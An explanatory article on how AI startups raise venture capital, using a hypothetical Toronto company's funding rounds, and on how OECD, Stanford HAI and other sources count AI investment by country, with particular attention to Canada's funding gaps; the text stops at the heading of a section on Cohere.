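# Where AI companies raise venture capital and where they incorporate: Canada, the United States and other countries

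## How venture capital works and what it means for a company to be in a country

Venture capital (VC) is money that investors put into young private companies in return for shares, in the hope that a few of those companies grow very large. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on it because building, training and running AI systems costs a great deal before revenue from customers covers the expense. US firms receive by far the largest share of venture capital invested in AI, according to *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, a brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Founders in Canada, Europe, Israel and India often take money from US investors, and some make a US company the parent of their business or move to the United States themselves. Whether a company that has done so still counts as Canadian, for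 example, depends on which facts about it one considers.

In a hypothetical example, two founders in Toronto start Harbord, which builds AI software for reading insurance claims. They incorporate it under Canadian law and hold 8 million shares between them.

### Who supplies the money

Harbord's first outside money is C$400,000 from an angel investor, a private individual who invests their own money, often before any fund will. Nobody can yet say what the company is worth, so the two sides sign a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), which gives the angel shares once a later investor sets a price.

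Larger sums come from venture funds. A fund pools money from limited partners, which include institutions such as pension funds and university endowments as well as some wealthy people. *Venture capital fund*, from BDC, the Canadian government's development bank for entrepreneurs, explains that a general partner manages the fund and chooses the companies. The limited partners take no part in choosing companies and cannot lose more than they committed. Carta's *The anatomy of a modern fund structure* describes this cap on their liability as a key protection. The general partner earns a fee and a share of the profits, called carried interest. Blakes' *Fund Formation 101* describes carried interest as payable only after the limited partners have recovered their capital and earned an agreed return.

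A fund also has an end date. BDC describes five years of investing followed by five years of supporting the companies the fund has backed. MLT Aikins' *An overview of private equity or venture capital fund timelines* gives the same ten-year term for a typical Canadian fund, with possible extensions of a year at a time. A manager who backs Harbord in the fund's second year therefore has about eight years to turn the shares into cash. Even a sound business is a poor fit for such a fund if it grows steadily and pays a modest dividend for thirty years.

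### Rounds and dilution

A round is an occasion when a company sells new shares. The first is usually the seed round, followed by Series A, Series B and so on.

Harbord's seed round pays to build a prototype and find out whether insurers want it. A Toronto fund leads the round and agrees with the founders to value the company at C$12 million before the new money arrives. The share price is based on 10 million shares: the founders' 8 million, 500,000 for the angel, whose SAFE converts at a discounted C$0.80 a share, and 1.5 million reserved for employees. Dividing C$12 million by 10 million gives a price of C$1.20 a share. The fund's C$3 million buys 2.5 million new shares, which is 20% of the new total of 12.5 million.

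The founders still have their 8 million shares, but these now make up 64% of the company. This is called dilution. When a company issues new shares, each existing share becomes a smaller fraction of the whole. The founders lose no money if the investment raises the company's value enough to make up for their smaller fraction. The shares reserved for employees count among those that exist before the investment, which lowers the price per share. The founders and the angel therefore bear the dilution from the reserve, while the new fund gets its full 20%. The *2025 Deal Points Report* (Grantmyre and Unruch, 2026), a review of Canadian venture deals by the law firm Osler, describes this treatment of the reserve as typical.

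Employees mostly receive options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed when the company grants the options. Torys' *Everything you need to know about startup equity*, a guide from another Canadian law firm, gives the standard schedule for earning them as four years, with none earned until the end of the first year.

Harbord then raises two more rounds. Series A money goes into developing the product, building the core team and winning customers. In this round, Harbord adds 2.5 million shares to the employee reserve and sells 5 million shares to a Montreal fund at C$3 each, raising C$15 million. In the Series B, a San Francisco fund buys another 5 million shares at C$8 each. Harbord spends the C$40 million on computing power and expanding into the US market.

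| | After seed | After Series A | After Series B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 64% | 40% | 32% |
| Angel investor | 4% | 2.5% | 2% |
| Employees | 12% | 20% | 16% |
| Toronto seed fund | 20% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Montreal fund (Series A) | – | 25% | 20% |
| San Francisco fund (Series B) | – | – | 20% |
| Value of the whole company | C$15 million | C$60 million | C$200 million |
| Value of the founders' shares | C$9.6 million | C$24 million | C$64 million |

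Harbord's founders give up ownership at a fairly ordinary pace. In Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026), which draws on companies that use Carta's share-registry software, the typical founding team holds a majority after the seed round and a minority after Series A. Companies that need more money go on to Series B, Series C and so on. Cohere, a Toronto developer of language models, had reached Series D by 2024.

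The seed fund's stake halves between the first column and the last. Major investors usually have pro-rata rights, which let them buy enough of each new round to keep their percentage, but a small fund that picked a good company early may not have the money to use them. Keeping 12.5% at Series B would have cost the Toronto fund C$5 million, more than its original investment.

Founders give up some control along with ownership. In the Canadian deals that Grantmyre and Unruch reviewed, the holders of common shares, who are mainly founders and employees, choose fewer than half of the directors on the average board after Series A. If an investor later suggests selling the company or moving its parent to another country, the founders may not be able to decide alone.

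### The exit

An exit is the event that turns investors' shares into cash, usually an acquisition or a stock market listing. Seven years after the seed round, a large software company offers C$500 million for Harbord, or C$20 for each of its 25 million shares. The founders receive C$160 million and the employees C$80 million, less what they pay to exercise their options. The angel receives C$10 million on an investment of C$400,000. The Toronto fund receives C$50 million on its C$3 million, the Montreal fund C$100 million on its C$15 million, and the San Francisco fund C$100 million on its C$40 million.

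At a lower sale price, the money is divided differently because the investors hold preferred shares, which pay out before common shares. Under the standard Canadian term, each investor can take either its original money back or its percentage of the sale, whichever is more. Lawyers call these shares non-participating. WilmerHale's *Financing Terms & Structures* explains that holders of "participating" shares first get their money back and then also share in what is left. Grantmyre and Unruch find participating shares uncommon in Canada.

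If the offer is C$120 million, the San Francisco fund's 20% would be worth C$24 million, so it takes its C$40 million back instead. The remaining C$80 million goes to the other 20 million shares at C$4 each, and the founders get C$32 million instead of the C$38.4 million that 32% of the full price would have given them. At C$50 million, the founders and employees get nothing, because the investors' combined claims come to C$58.4 million.

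The C$120 million offer would also divide the investors. The Toronto fund would more than triple its money and is close to the end of its ten-year term. The San Francisco fund would only break even and may have years left to wait for something better. Shareholder agreements deal with such disputes through a drag-along clause, which requires everyone else to sell once the board and agreed proportions of the shareholders approve a sale.

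Investors cash out more slowly through a listing. The company sells shares to the public, and preferred shares normally convert into common shares if the listing raises more than a set amount. Early investors then sell on the exchange over time. Some shareholders cash out before an acquisition or listing by selling their shares to a new investor during a later funding round. Grantmyre and Unruch link the frequency of these secondary sales to a shortage of listings and, to a lesser extent, of acquisitions.

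After the manager takes its share, Harbord's Toronto fund passes the rest of its C$50 million from the sale to its limited partners. The San Francisco fund does the same with its proceeds, wherever its limited partners live. A company can therefore keep its staff in Toronto while much of the gain from its growth goes abroad.

### Why a few companies produce most of a fund's return

Most startups do not end like Harbord. In CFA Institute's *Three Levers That Drive VC Returns* (2026), Scott Shane, a professor of entrepreneurship who also manages a venture fund, describes a made-up but plausible portfolio of 100 investments of US$1 million each. Sixty return nothing, 25 return 1.8 times the money invested, ten return 5 times, four return 18 times and one returns 50 times. Shane puts the total at US$260 million, but the listed outcomes add up to US$217 million.

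On the listed figures, the five best companies bring in US$122 million. The other 95 cost US$95 million and return US$95 million, so the fund's entire profit comes from the top five. This happens because an investor can lose only what it put in but can make many times that amount when a company succeeds.

Shane nonetheless argues that investors think too much about the big winners, and that a fund gains more from paying lower prices and avoiding failures than from slightly better odds of a 50-fold success. The argument has some merit, but the calculation counts only the single 50-fold company as a big winner. The four 18-fold companies together bring in more than that company, and better odds of finding them would also help.

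It is doubtful that anyone can improve those odds. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) compared investors' portfolios with portfolios of companies drawn at random from the same year, industry and region. Because the data held no valuations, the paper used an indirect measure of success, the size of a company's next round divided by the size of its current round. The real portfolios were no more likely than the random ones to show very high multiples. This measure reflects success in raising more money, and cash returned to investors could look different.

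If investors cannot tell in advance which companies will win, it makes sense for them to back only companies that could become enormous. Venture funds will not be interested in a founder's plan for a solid C$30 million business, and a founder with a small home market has to explain early on how the company will sell abroad. Spreading money over many companies helps only up to a point, because startups' fortunes are seldom independent. One change in the market can hurt forty AI companies at once. *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (2026) examines this problem.

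### Four things "a Canadian company" can mean

When Harbord starts, nobody needs to ask what country it is in. Later on the question has four separate answers.

The first concerns incorporation, the legal creation of a company under one jurisdiction's law. A group may contain several companies, and the most important here is the parent company at the top, whose shares the founders and investors own. If Harbord sets up a US subsidiary to employ salespeople in New York, or takes US money, its parent is still Canadian. Torys' *Cross-border funding for startups* says Canadian founders do not need a US company to raise money from US investors, and that the investment usually goes into the parent, whichever country that is in.

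The second is tax residence, which determines which country treats the company as its own for income tax. According to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Residency of a corporation*, practically any company incorporated in Canada is resident there. A foreign company can also be resident if its "central management and control" is in Canada, which usually means that its directors actually meet and make decisions there. If two countries both claim a company as resident, the tax treaty between them generally assigns it to the country where it was created. Another tax status, Canadian-controlled private corporation (CCPC), also depends on who controls the company, so Harbord could lose it without moving anything.

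Headquarters are more loosely defined, as the place from which senior managers run the business day to day. Relocation means moving the headquarters to another country, with or without the staff. The last of the four is where most of the employees work, which may matter most to a local economy.

After Series B, which country Harbord is in begins to depend on the definition used. The chief executive and the heads of sales and finance move to San Francisco to be near customers, so the headquarters are now in the United States. The parent is still a Canadian corporation and resident in Canada for tax, and the engineers are still in Toronto.

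The founders could also have left the headquarters where it was and changed the parent through a flip. A flip is a reorganisation that puts a new foreign parent above an existing company. The new parent is usually a Delaware corporation, a company formed under the law of the US state of Delaware, which is the usual form for US startups. The shareholders exchange their shares in the old company for shares in the new parent, and the old company continues as a subsidiary.

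| | Parent's incorporation | Parent's tax residence | Headquarters | Most staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbord at its founding | Canada | Canada | Canada | Canada |
| After relocation without a flip | Canada | Canada | United States | Canada |
| After a flip without relocation | United States | United States | Canada | Canada |
| After both | United States | United States | United States | Canada |

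The third row needs a qualification. A Delaware parent whose board meets in Toronto could be considered tax resident in both countries, and it is treated as a US resident only because of the usual treaty rule. Without a treaty, a company can be incorporated in one country and tax resident in another. If the founders had chosen a Cayman Islands parent, kept the board and its decisions in Toronto, opened executive offices in San Francisco and hired most of their engineers in London, the four answers would have been four different places.

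A flip may change very little for the engineers in Toronto. They can keep their desks and their employer, since the Canadian subsidiary remains incorporated and tax-resident in Canada. Investors, however, now hold their shares in the new parent company. A flip can also change the company's nationality in statistics. If Harbord flipped without relocating, it would be Canadian in a count by headquarters and American in a count by the parent's place of incorporation.

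## Which countries' AI companies get the money, and how it is counted

AI companies in the United States raised between 75% and 83% of the world's private AI investment in 2025, depending on the source. The OECD gives the lower share, based on US$258.7 billion of venture capital for AI companies worldwide. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's research institute HAI, gives the higher share, based on US$344.7 billion of private investment. The choice of source matters far more for some other countries, such as the United Kingdom, whose total in the OECD data is more than double its total in the Stanford data.

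### Two counts of the same year

The OECD takes its data from Preqin, a British firm that tracks private investment. Stanford HAI uses a database from another company, Quid.

| 2025, US$ billion | OECD | Stanford HAI |
|---|---|---|
| World | 258.7 | 344.7 |
| United States | 194 | 285.9 |
| China | 13.9 | 12.4 |
| United Kingdom | 13.8 | 5.9 |
| Rest of Europe | 15.8 | 15.0 |
| All countries except the United States | 64.7 | 58.8 |

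"Rest of Europe" in the OECD column means the 27 members of the European Union. In the Stanford HAI column it means the total for Europe minus the UK, which assumes that the European total includes the UK.

Stanford HAI's world total is US$86 billion higher than the other source's. Its figure for the United States is higher by slightly more than that, and its total for all other countries is slightly lower. The two sources have similar figures for China and continental Europe.

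Scope probably explains much of the US gap. Stanford HAI counts both venture capital and private equity, which usually goes to more established companies. It covers AI companies that have received more than US$1.5 million since 2013. The OECD counts only venture capital, including money from the venture arms of large corporations. The biggest US rounds do not always fit that definition. CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026), a quarterly review from a market research firm, classes OpenAI's US$122 billion round of early 2026 as a corporate minority investment, with Amazon and Nvidia among the investors. Anyone compiling a venture capital total has to decide whether to include such rounds. CB Insights' quarterly figures for AI companies in 2025 add up to US$217.4 billion, lower than either of the other totals.

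Both main counts leave out some money. *Preqin data*, the OECD's note on its methods, excludes mergers and purchases of existing shares because that money goes to another investor instead of the company. Stanford HAI reports acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings separately from private investment.

Each source also decides which companies count as AI companies. The OECD uses Preqin's industry labels and an automated search of company descriptions for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision". A similar search identifies companies working on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The OECD's 2025 total for generative AI is US$35.3 billion, while Stanford HAI's is US$170.9 billion. The OECD total is less than the US$40 billion that Stanford HAI lists for a single OpenAI round, so either the OECD's keywords miss OpenAI or Preqin records only part of the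 round.

The UK gap is harder to explain because Stanford HAI's wider scope should give the UK a higher total than the OECD's, but its figure is US$7.9 billion lower. Neither publication gives a reason. A few large deals are the most likely cause. According to the OECD, three deals brought UK companies US$6.7 billion in 2025. Without them, the UK total would be US$7.1 billion, not far above Stanford HAI's US$5.9 billion. Quid may not count those companies as AI companies, or may place them in another country. It could also have classified the deals as minority stakes, but minority stakes and public offerings together totaled only about US$22.6 billion worldwide, so the UK would need to account for about a third of that.

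### Canada beside the United States, Israel and Europe

Canadian AI companies raised US$4.28 billion in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count. That is 1.5% of the US figure, though Canada has about 12% of the US population. The table shows Stanford HAI's figures per person, using approximate 2025 populations, and per newly funded company.

| | Population (million) | Investment (US$ billion) | Investment per person (US$) | Newly funded companies | Newly funded companies per million people | Investment per newly funded company (US$ million) |
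|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 342 | 285.88 | 836 | 1,953 | 5.7 | 146 |
| Israel | 10 | 3.58 | 358 | 64 | 6.4 | 56 |
| Canada | 42 | 4.28 | 102 | 79 | 1.9 | 54 |
| United Kingdom | 70 | 5.90 | 84 | 172 | 2.5 | 34 |
| France | 69 | 4.36 | 63 | 84 | 1.2 | 52 |
| Germany | 84 | 3.89 | 46 | 92 | 1.1 | 42 |
| China | 1,405 | 12.41 | 9 | 161 | 0.1 | 77 |
| India | 1,460 | 4.09 | 3 | 108 | 0.1 | 38 |

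The last column shows how much money a country attracts relative to the number of companies entering the market. It does not show what a typical new company raised, because the investment figures include rounds for older companies such as OpenAI.

US companies raised 8.2 times as much per person as Canadian ones. The United States had three times as many newly funded companies per person, with 2.7 times as much investment per company. Israel raised 3.5 times as much per person as Canada, almost entirely because it had more newly funded companies per person. Investment per company was about the same in the two countries.

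Giant rounds explain only part of the gap between the United States and Canada. Deals of more than US$1 billion made up almost half of AI venture capital in the OECD data for 2025. Even if all of those deals had gone to US companies, US companies would still have raised about US$65 billion from smaller deals, or US$190 per person. That is nearly twice Canada's US$102 per person, which includes deals of every size, although the two figures come from different databases.

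Canada raised about 60% more per person than France and more than twice as much as Germany. Those figures cover a single year, but Canada also leads both countries over a longer period. Stanford HAI counts US$19.6 billion for Canada from 2013 to 2025, compared with US$17.2 billion for Germany and US$15.6 billion for France. Canada's total is the fourth largest in the world, after those of the United States, China and the UK.

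Whether Canada is ahead of the UK depends on the measure. Canada raised more per person in Stanford HAI's 2025 data, but the UK had more newly funded companies per person. The UK is slightly ahead when the totals for the whole period from 2013 are divided by today's populations, at US$487 per person to Canada's US$466. The OECD's UK total for 2025 comes to about US$197 per person, or US$101 without the three largest deals. Israel and the United States had the highest ratios of venture investment to gross domestic product in an OECD comparison for 2024, at slightly less than 0.4%, followed by the UK and Canada.

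The investment gap between Canada and the United States has also grown. Private AI investment per person from 2013 to 2024, again calculated with today's populations, was 3.8 times as high in the United States as in Canada. In 2025 the US total rose by 160%, while the European total rose by 7%.

### How a few deals make a country's total

According to the OECD, mega deals (rounds of more than US$100 million) made up about 73% of the value of AI venture capital in 2025, and the five largest brought in nearly US$63 billion, about a quarter of the world total. The average deal was worth US$35.8 million and the median deal US$5 million. In Stanford HAI's count, 344 of the 5,505 private AI deals were worth more than US$100 million.

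A single large round seldom changes the US total much, though OpenAI's rounds have become an exception. In smaller countries, a few companies can double or halve the total. In the OECD data, for example, three deals worth US$6.7 billion made up about half of everything UK AI companies raised.

*AI startups drive Europe's best funding quarter in four years* (Dina, 2026) reports figures for the third quarter of 2026 from Crunchbase, a database of startups. French companies in all industries raised US$4.8 billion, of which about US$3.5 billion went to Mistral, a Paris developer of language models. UK companies raised US$7.5 billion, the most in Europe. That included US$3.36 billion that Nscale, a data centre company, raised through a convertible note, which is a loan that can turn into shares. If Crunchbase had treated the note as debt, the UK total would have been US$4.1 billion, behind Germany's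 US$5 billion and France's US$4.8 billion. Tech.eu's *European startup funding Q3 2026* (2026) lists Nscale's September financing as debt and leaves debt out of its equity total.

Canada's totals are at least as sensitive to single large deals. In the first quarter of 2026, CB Insights counted 43 AI deals in Canada worth US$1.1 billion. Waabi, a Toronto company that develops self-driving trucks, raised US$750 million that quarter. If CB Insights counts Waabi as an AI company, the other 42 deals totalled about US$350 million. Canada had 2% of the world's AI deals in the quarter and 0.5% of the money.

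The number of deals is a better measure of how many companies can find investors, while the dollar total better indicates who can afford the computing power for large AI models. If one Canadian company raised US$1 billion in a year, the dollar total would look like a boom even if seed funding had disappeared.

### Which country a company belongs to

The OECD's method note assigns each company to "the country where it is located". It does not define location for a company whose parent, headquarters and staff are in different countries, and it has no rule for a company that moves. A flip could change a country's total only if Preqin treats the new parent's country as the company's location.

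A company's earlier rounds might also be reassigned to its new country. The note lists the country as a fact about the company, like its name and the year it began, and the date and amount as facts about the deal. If Preqin keeps only one country for each company and updates it after a move, the new country will apply to the earlier rounds too. Harbord, the hypothetical Toronto company, raised C$58.4 million from its angel investment through its Series B. If Preqin later changed Harbord's country to the United States, the whole sum would be counted as American, including the C$3 million that a Toronto fund invested when Harbord had no presence outside Canada, and Canada's totals for those past years would fall.

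Moves like this change Canada's total much more than the US total, in percentage terms. If Stanford HAI's 2025 total for Canada included a US$500 million round for one company, and Quid reclassified that company as American, Canada's total would fall by 12%, from US$4.28 billion to US$3.78 billion. The US total would rise by less than 0.2%.

If successful companies are more likely than others to move, the statistics will understate how much money goes to companies that began in Canada. They may also overstate how much activity remains there, since a database can list a company's headquarters as Canadian long after most of its hiring has moved elsewhere. Neither source publishes a list of reclassified companies, so the size of these errors is unknown.

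### Which country the money comes from

The OECD also estimates where investors are. When investors from several countries join a round, it divides the money equally among those countries.

If a Canadian company raises US$70 million from a US fund, US$15 million from a Canadian fund and US$5 million from a British fund, the OECD's rule credits each country with US$30 million, a third of the total. That is twice what the Canadian fund invested, six times what the British fund invested and less than half of what the US fund invested. The result would be the same if the US$70 million had come from three US funds, because the rule splits the total equally among the investors' countries, regardless of how many investors each country has.

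The rule is crude, but the available data may not allow a better one. Preqin supplies the total for a deal and the names and countries of the investors, and the method note has no mention of figures for what each investor paid. The errors would even out if investors from every country were equally likely to take large and small shares of a round, but not if one country's funds usually lead and foreign funds join with smaller amounts.

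By this method, US investors supplied US$124 billion of AI venture capital in 2025, or 56% of the money whose investor country the OECD could identify. UK investors supplied US$20.7 billion, Chinese investors US$17.2 billion and EU investors US$14.5 billion. The OECD could not identify an investor country for about US$36 billion of the US$258.7 billion total, so the US share of the total was between 48% and 62%, depending on how much of that money was American.

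Either figure is below the 75% that US companies received, and the OECD describes the United States as a net recipient of AI venture capital. On these numbers, foreign investors put more into US companies than US investors put into foreign ones. That may well be true, but the equal split alone could produce the same result. CB Insights names four US investors and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, among the investors in OpenAI's US$122 billion round. If those five had been the only investors, the OECD's rule would credit half the round, US$61 billion, to the United Arab Emirates, however little MGX had paid.

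The money may also not have originated in the investor's country. Investors in the Cayman Islands provided about 2% of the 2025 total, which the OECD links to differences in tax regimes. A fund's limited partners may be in a different country from the fund. If a Canadian pension fund invests through a San Francisco venture fund, the money counts as American under the OECD's method.

### State money in China

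The figures for China leave out much of the government financing of AI. Chinese authorities set up guidance funds, which invest both to earn a return and to advance the state's economic priorities. Stanford HAI cites estimates that these funds invested US$912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including US$184 billion in AI companies.

That is more than the US$131.8 billion of private investment that Stanford HAI counts for Chinese AI companies from 2013 to 2025. US companies raised 5.7 times as much private money as Chinese ones over those years. Adding the guidance funds to the Chinese total lowers the ratio to 2.4.

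The lower ratio is only rough, because the two sums cover different years and may overlap. Private and state investors can take part in the same round, and databases include some state money. CB Insights, for instance, lists the state-backed National Green Development Fund among the investors in a US$369 million round for the Chinese semiconductor company Simic Holdings in January 2026.

The estimate also ends in 2023, so it can't be used to correct the 2025 figure. US$184 billion over 24 years averages US$7.7 billion a year. Adding that to China's US$12.4 billion of private investment in 2025 gives about US$20 billion, still a fourteenth of the US total. State spending has probably exceeded that average in recent years. In March 2025, China announced a US$138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies.

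### The figures for 2026

CB Insights' first count of worldwide AI funding for January to March 2026 was US$226.2 billion, more than its total for all of 2025. OpenAI's round made up 54% of the quarter's funding. US companies received 91% of the world total for the quarter, or 81% excluding OpenAI's round.

No single source gives AI figures by country for all three quarters so far, and the available totals differ in what they cover.

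| 2026 | Source | Industries | United States (US$ billion) | Europe (US$ billion) | China (US$ billion) | Canada (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | CB Insights | AI only | 206.0 | 10.5 | – | 1.1 |
| Second quarter | KPMG | All | 144.9 | 25.6 | 35.1 | 1.5 |
| Third quarter | Dina | AI only | 61 (all of North America) | 18.8 | – | – |

CB Insights reports US$8.0 billion for Asia as a whole in the first quarter, with no separate figure for Chinese AI companies. It counts Israel as part of Europe.

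The second-quarter figures come from *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), the accounting firm KPMG's analysis of data from PitchBook, another investment database. Anthropic's US$65 billion round was 45% of the US total. China had its best quarter in more than four years, helped by US$7.4 billion for DeepSeek, which develops language models, and large rounds for ByteDance, StepFun and Moonshot AI. Together, those four companies raised US$14.9 billion, about ten times what Canadian companies in all industries raised that quarter. Canada's total was down from US$1.9 billion in the first quarter.

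In the third quarter, North American AI companies raised a little over three times as much as European ones, whereas in the first quarter US companies had raised almost 20 times as much. Most of that change comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Dina reported that neither closed another giant round, and that North American funding across all industries fell by 35% from the previous quarter. European AI companies also had a strong quarter, taking a record 75% of the region's venture funding.

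PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association, the industry's trade body, publish a separate count for the United States alone. SiliconANGLE's *US venture funding hits $412.7B in first half as AI deals dominate* (2026) gives their figure for AI companies from January to June as US$355.9 billion. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) attributes 82.7% of the US$515.8 billion in US deal value for the first nine months to AI, or about US$427 billion. The difference implies roughly US$71 billion for the third quarter, about US$10 billion more than Crunchbase counted for all of North America.

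Recent figures also change as databases add deals they had missed. By July 2026, CB Insights' *AIming high* (2026) had revised the world total for the first quarter from US$226.2 billion to US$237.6 billion. The added US$11.4 billion was more than CB Insights had first counted for all of Europe's AI companies that quarter.

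## Canada's supply of venture money and where it runs short

Canadian startups raised C$8.0 billion in 571 venture capital deals in 2025, according to the *Year-End 2025 Market Reports* from the Canadian Venture Capital and Private Equity Association (CVCA), the industry's trade body. Canadian investors fund most small rounds without foreign investors but rarely fund a large one alone, and companies that build their own AI models need the largest rounds.

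### Who supplies the money

The limited partners of Canadian venture funds include pension funds, wealthy families, banks and governments. Banks and other lenders also offer venture debt, which is loans to companies that have venture investors. CVCA counted a record C$1.4 billion of it in 2025.

McLauchlan (2026), in *The feds plan to merge BDC and EDC*, describes the investment arm of BDC, the state-owned development bank, as Canada's most active venture investor, both a limited partner in many funds and a direct buyer of startups' shares. Fund managers have complained privately since 2023 that BDC can both invest in their funds and compete with them for deals, according to Soltys (2026), in *VCCI exposes the bottleneck in Canadian VC*. In November 2026 the federal government announced that it would merge BDC with Export Development Canada, the country's export credit agency. The merger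 will probably take years.

*Canadian VC dollar deployment sees first early-year increase since 2021* (2026), from the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, credits BDC with C$831.5 million across 34 deals in the first half of 2026. That would be 31% of all venture capital invested in Canada in that period, but the C$831.5 million may well include money that other investors put into the same rounds.

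Canada's large pension funds play a small role in domestic venture capital. Fund managers have long urged them to do more, "without much response", according to McIntyre (2026) in *U.S. venture investors are backing fewer Canadian deals, bucking a years-long trend*.

### From seed rounds to rounds of C$50 million

Seed deals make up a growing share of venture deals in Canada, mainly because later deals have become scarcer. *BDC warns that Canadian startups rely too much on foreign capital* (McIntyre, 2026) reports BDC's finding that seed rounds and the smaller pre-seed rounds before them made up 66% of deals in 2025, up from 54% in 2022. Applied to the deal totals for those years, these percentages imply that pre-seed and seed deals fell by about 8%, from roughly 410 to 380, while later deals fell by more than 40%, from roughly 350 to 190.

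The sharpest drop in 2025 came just after the seed stage. The figures below come from CVCA's data, as reported in BetaKit's *Capital concentrates as Canadian VC market narrows* (2026) and McIntyre's *Canadian VC ended 2025 with its strongest fourth quarter on record* (2026).

| Stage | Change in money invested, 2024 to 2025 | Change in number of deals |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | –2% | –4% |
| Series A and B | –33% | –28% |
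| Series C and later | +25% | – |
| Growth (established companies) | +60% | – |

Seed funding held steady at a low level after BDC recorded a 45% fall the year before. A company that raised seed money in 2023 or 2024 was therefore looking for its Series A in a much smaller market.

Most of the money went to a few companies. Twenty-six deals of C$50 million or more accounted for C$5.3 billion, an average of about C$204 million each. The other 545 deals totalled C$2.7 billion, an average of about C$5 million each.

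Foreign investors provide most of the money in Canada's largest venture deals. From 2013 to 2024, rounds with only Canadian investors made up 68% of deals under C$5 million, 41% of those between C$5 million and C$20 million, and 14% of those over C$50 million. In 2025, according to BDC's *Canada must scale what it creates* (2026), foreign investors provided 80% to 90% of the capital in deals of C$50 million or more. Based on CVCA's total for those 26 deals, the foreign share would be about C$4.2 billion to C$4.8 billion, more than half of all the venture capital invested in Canada that year, and the Canadian share would be at most C$1.1 billion.

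The foreign share may be somewhat lower than 80% to 90%. BDC's *Canada's Venture Capital Landscape* (2025) reports that 78% of the money invested in 2024 went into rounds with at least one foreign investor, but those rounds also included Canadian money. BDC estimates that US investors supplied 40% of all venture capital in Canada, based on anecdotal evidence that they usually take more than half of a round they join. If BDC also counted whole rounds to calculate the 80% to 90% figure, that figure overstates how much money came from abroad.

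BDC warns that relying heavily on foreign capital could move ownership, intellectual property and decisions out of Canada. BDC has an interest in this, because its own role as an investor would grow if Canada tried to replace that capital.

### How much of it goes to AI

AI companies took somewhere between 40% and 54% of Canadian venture money in 2025, up from between 26% and 30% in 2024.

The lowest figure comes from Inovia Capital, a Montreal venture firm that analysed PitchBook data. Hemmadi (2026), in *New data shows how AI is eating software investment*, explains that Inovia counted only "AI-native" companies, whose products would not work or be useful without AI. These companies received 40% of US$5.6 billion, or about US$2.2 billion. BDC puts the share at nearly half. Its 2024 figure, also based on PitchBook data, was four percentage points above Inovia's, so a broader definition of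 an AI company probably explains much of the difference.

The highest figure, 54%, comes from the law firm Osler and covers only its own clients. Lexpert's *Investment in artificial intelligence spikes between 2024 and 2025* reports that AI companies made up only 23.6% of the deals in that sample. Grantmyre and Unruch put the sample at 140 clients, whose financings were worth US$4.5 billion. These figures imply an average of about US$74 million for an AI deal and US$19 million for any other. Osler's sample has a quarter as many deals as CVCA's, but they were worth about C$6.3 billion (at C$1.40 to the US dollar), nearly 80% of CVCA's total. AI companies raise many of the largest rounds, so a sample with so many large rounds will show a high AI share.

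None of the three is easy to reconcile with Stanford HAI's count of US$4.28 billion for Canadian AI companies in 2025. That would be about three-quarters of the US$5.6 billion that Inovia found for all industries. Stanford HAI's wider scope may explain the difference.

Two companies account for about 60% of Inovia's AI total. Cohere, the Toronto developer of language models, raised US$600 million in 2025, and Waabi, the self-driving truck company, raised US$750 million in a Series C. The next largest AI rounds that Hemmadi lists were US$122 million for Blue J, which makes tax software, and US$84 million for Moonvalley, which generates video. Kory Jeffrey, a partner at Inovia, told Hemmadi that companies like Cohere and Waabi need huge sums for computing power and specialist researchers, while a company that builds an application on top of existing models needs much less.

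Annual figures can also shift depending on how a source dates a large round such as Waabi's. The company announced the round in January 2026, but corporate filings dated it to 2025. CVCA counted it in the fourth quarter of 2025, when it made up more than 25% of the money invested, while CB Insights counted it in the first quarter of 2026.

### What a Canadian fund can afford

Eleven Canadian venture funds raised C$1.8 billion in 2025, according to BDC, or about C$164 million each. If a fund puts at most 10% of its money into one company, so that a single failure can't ruin it, the average fund could invest about C$16 million. Cohere's US$600 million round was worth about C$840 million. At that limit, all eleven funds together could have provided about a fifth of the round, and filling it would have taken about 51 funds of the same average size.

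Fund sizes vary widely around the average. BetaKit's *A perfect storm* (2026) reports a separate count by RBCx, the technology banking arm of Royal Bank of Canada. RBCx found that 21 funds raised a total of C$2.1 billion in 2025, with 83% of the money going to the five largest.

| Funds raised in 2025 | Average size | 10% of the fund | Funds needed for Cohere's 2025 funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 funds in BDC's count | C$164 million | C$16 million | 51 |
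| Five largest in RBCx's count | C$349 million | C$35 million | 24 |
| Other 16 in RBCx's count | C$22 million | C$2.2 million | about 380 |

Harbord, the hypothetical Toronto company, could raise its C$3 million seed round from two of the small funds. An average fund in BDC's count could barely cover its C$15 million Series A. To cover the C$40 million Series B alone, a Canadian investor would need a C$400 million fund, which is larger than the average of the top five.

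In practice the limit is tighter, because the 10% has to cover every round the fund joins in the same company. A fund that spends C$16 million on a company's Series A has nothing left to maintain its ownership percentage at Series B. RBCx found that only 42% of the capital in Canadian funds was for new investments, with the rest reserved for companies the funds had already invested in.

Some investors can get around the limit by sharing a round with other funds or by running more than one fund. Inovia helped lead Cohere's 2025 round. *Inovia secures $200-million USD first close for sixth early-stage VC fund* (Scott, 2026) reports that the firm had US$200 million in October 2026 for a new fund that invests in young companies. At 10%, that fund could put about C$28 million into a single company.

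At the end of 2024, Canadian venture funds together held C$11.5 billion that they had raised but not yet invested. BDC judged this adequate for the near term, and it was more than startups in Canada raised from all investors in 2025. But the money was spread across many funds, much of it was reserved for existing investments, and some Canadian firms invest abroad. A Series C company in Toronto needs two or three investors who can each put in C$50 million or more, and few Canadian funds are big enough to do that.

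Small venture funds are also harder for pension funds to invest in. If a pension fund wants to own no more than a fifth of any venture fund, it can put at most about C$33 million into one of average size. Checking the fund's manager may take as much work as checking a much larger investment, for a sum that would barely affect pensioners' returns. Pension funds could avoid the problem by investing directly in large rounds or by backing fewer, bigger funds.

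### Cohere's C$7 billion round

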